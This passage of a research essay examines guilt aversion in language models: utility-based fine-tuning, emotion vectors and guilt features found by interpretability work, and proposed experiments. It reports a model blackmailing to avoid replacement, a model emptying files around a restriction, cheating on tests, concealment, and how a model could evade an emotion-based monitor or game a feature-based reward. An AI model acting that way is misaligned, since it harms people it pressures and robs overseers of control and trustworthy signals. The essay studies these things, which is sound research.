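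None of these rewards depends on what a partner expects. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes closest in fine-tuning research to using beliefs. It uses economists' utility functions to generate training examples. The researchers calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for one with a moral preference in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves after the other, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to copy those choices. The calculation includes beliefs about how often an opponent cooperates (33%, 28% and 11% for the game's three decisions). These first-order beliefs stay the same whoever the opponent is.

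The same approach could produce a guilt-averse model. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's trust game, for example, if Bob's guilt sensitivity θ is 2.5, he shares when he thinks Ann expected a payoff above 0.8. A designer could write many versions of the game that state different expectations, and train the model to share above the cutoff and keep the money below it. The designer could then test whether the model finds the right cutoff in games with other payoffs. Nobody seems to have tried this.

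### Guilt representations inside models

Models may already contain a representation that a designer could use as a guilt signal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories, and averaged that activity for each emotion. They then subtracted what all the emotions had in common, which left a separate pattern, or "emotion vector", for each one.

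The "guilty" vector makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. To check that the vectors respond to situations as well as to emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. In their prompt for guilt, the user had forgotten their mother's birthday, and she then found out they had been at a party. This is a clear case of letting someone down, though by the user rather than the model.

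Adding an emotion vector to the network's activity can change what the model does. In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues do not describe a similar experiment with guilt. They also found that the vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text rather than a lasting state of the assistant, so the model has no obvious equivalent of DECIDE-SIM's guilt variable, which stays high for several turns. The results do not imply that the model feels anything.

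Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case during training in which the model showed apparent guilt about its own conduct. The task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool for doing so. As the model considered emptying the files instead, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. (A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to respond to one recognizable concept.) The model emptied the files anyway.

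In other experiments on early versions of the model, Anthropic found that moderately amplifying a feature linked to wrongdoing sometimes made a harmful action more likely, perhaps by drawing attention to it. Amplifying the feature strongly made the model refuse, which Anthropic attributes to a "guilt/refusal circuit". Vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia made the model think longer and take fewer destructive actions, while those for "peaceful" and "relaxed" had the opposite effect. Guilt is a negative emotion too, but the vectors for "perfectionist" and "cautious" helped in the same way, so the benefit may come from caution rather than negative emotion.

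Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether emotion vectors identify what drives behaviour. Desperation increases cheating on programming tests, even though it is a negative emotion. Peiris suggests that the model mainly represents the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left or knowing that someone is watching. The emotion vectors would then pick up only the part of that representation that people usually describe in emotional terms. Peiris proposes testing this by measuring emotion vectors in episodes where the model hid what it was doing, for which Anthropic reported features but not emotion vectors. If the vectors stay flat while features for concealment are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss the concealment.

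The same doubt applies to the guilt feature. In the file episode, the model got around an implied restriction, but its solution was valid and had no obvious victim. The feature may respond to breaking rules, whether or not anyone is worse off.

Anthropic used features to monitor training but never as a direct training signal. If a designer subtracted the guilt feature's activity from the reward, the model could get more reward by behaving better or by doing the same things without activating the feature. The second is a version of the incentive to underestimate harm, and it would also make the feature useless for monitoring.

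### Whether models respond to a partner's expectations

Language models should be able to estimate what a partner expects. Sofroniew and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4, now an old model, matched or beat people on some theory-of-mind tests and reasoned about beliefs about beliefs at an adult level. Another study they cite found that researchers can tell from a model's internal activity whether a character holds a belief, and can change the model's answers by altering that activity. A designer might be able to estimate φ from this activity.

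No published experiment seems to have tested whether models *act* on a partner's expectations in the way guilt aversion predicts. This would be easier to test in models than in people, whose differences in generosity can hide a response to expectations. With a language model, a researcher can run the same dictator game thousands of times in separate conversations and change only the amount that the recipient expects. The number might still influence the model just because it appears in the prompt. To check for this, the researcher could use half of the prompts to present the same number as the expectation of a recipient in some other pair, whom the model cannot let down.
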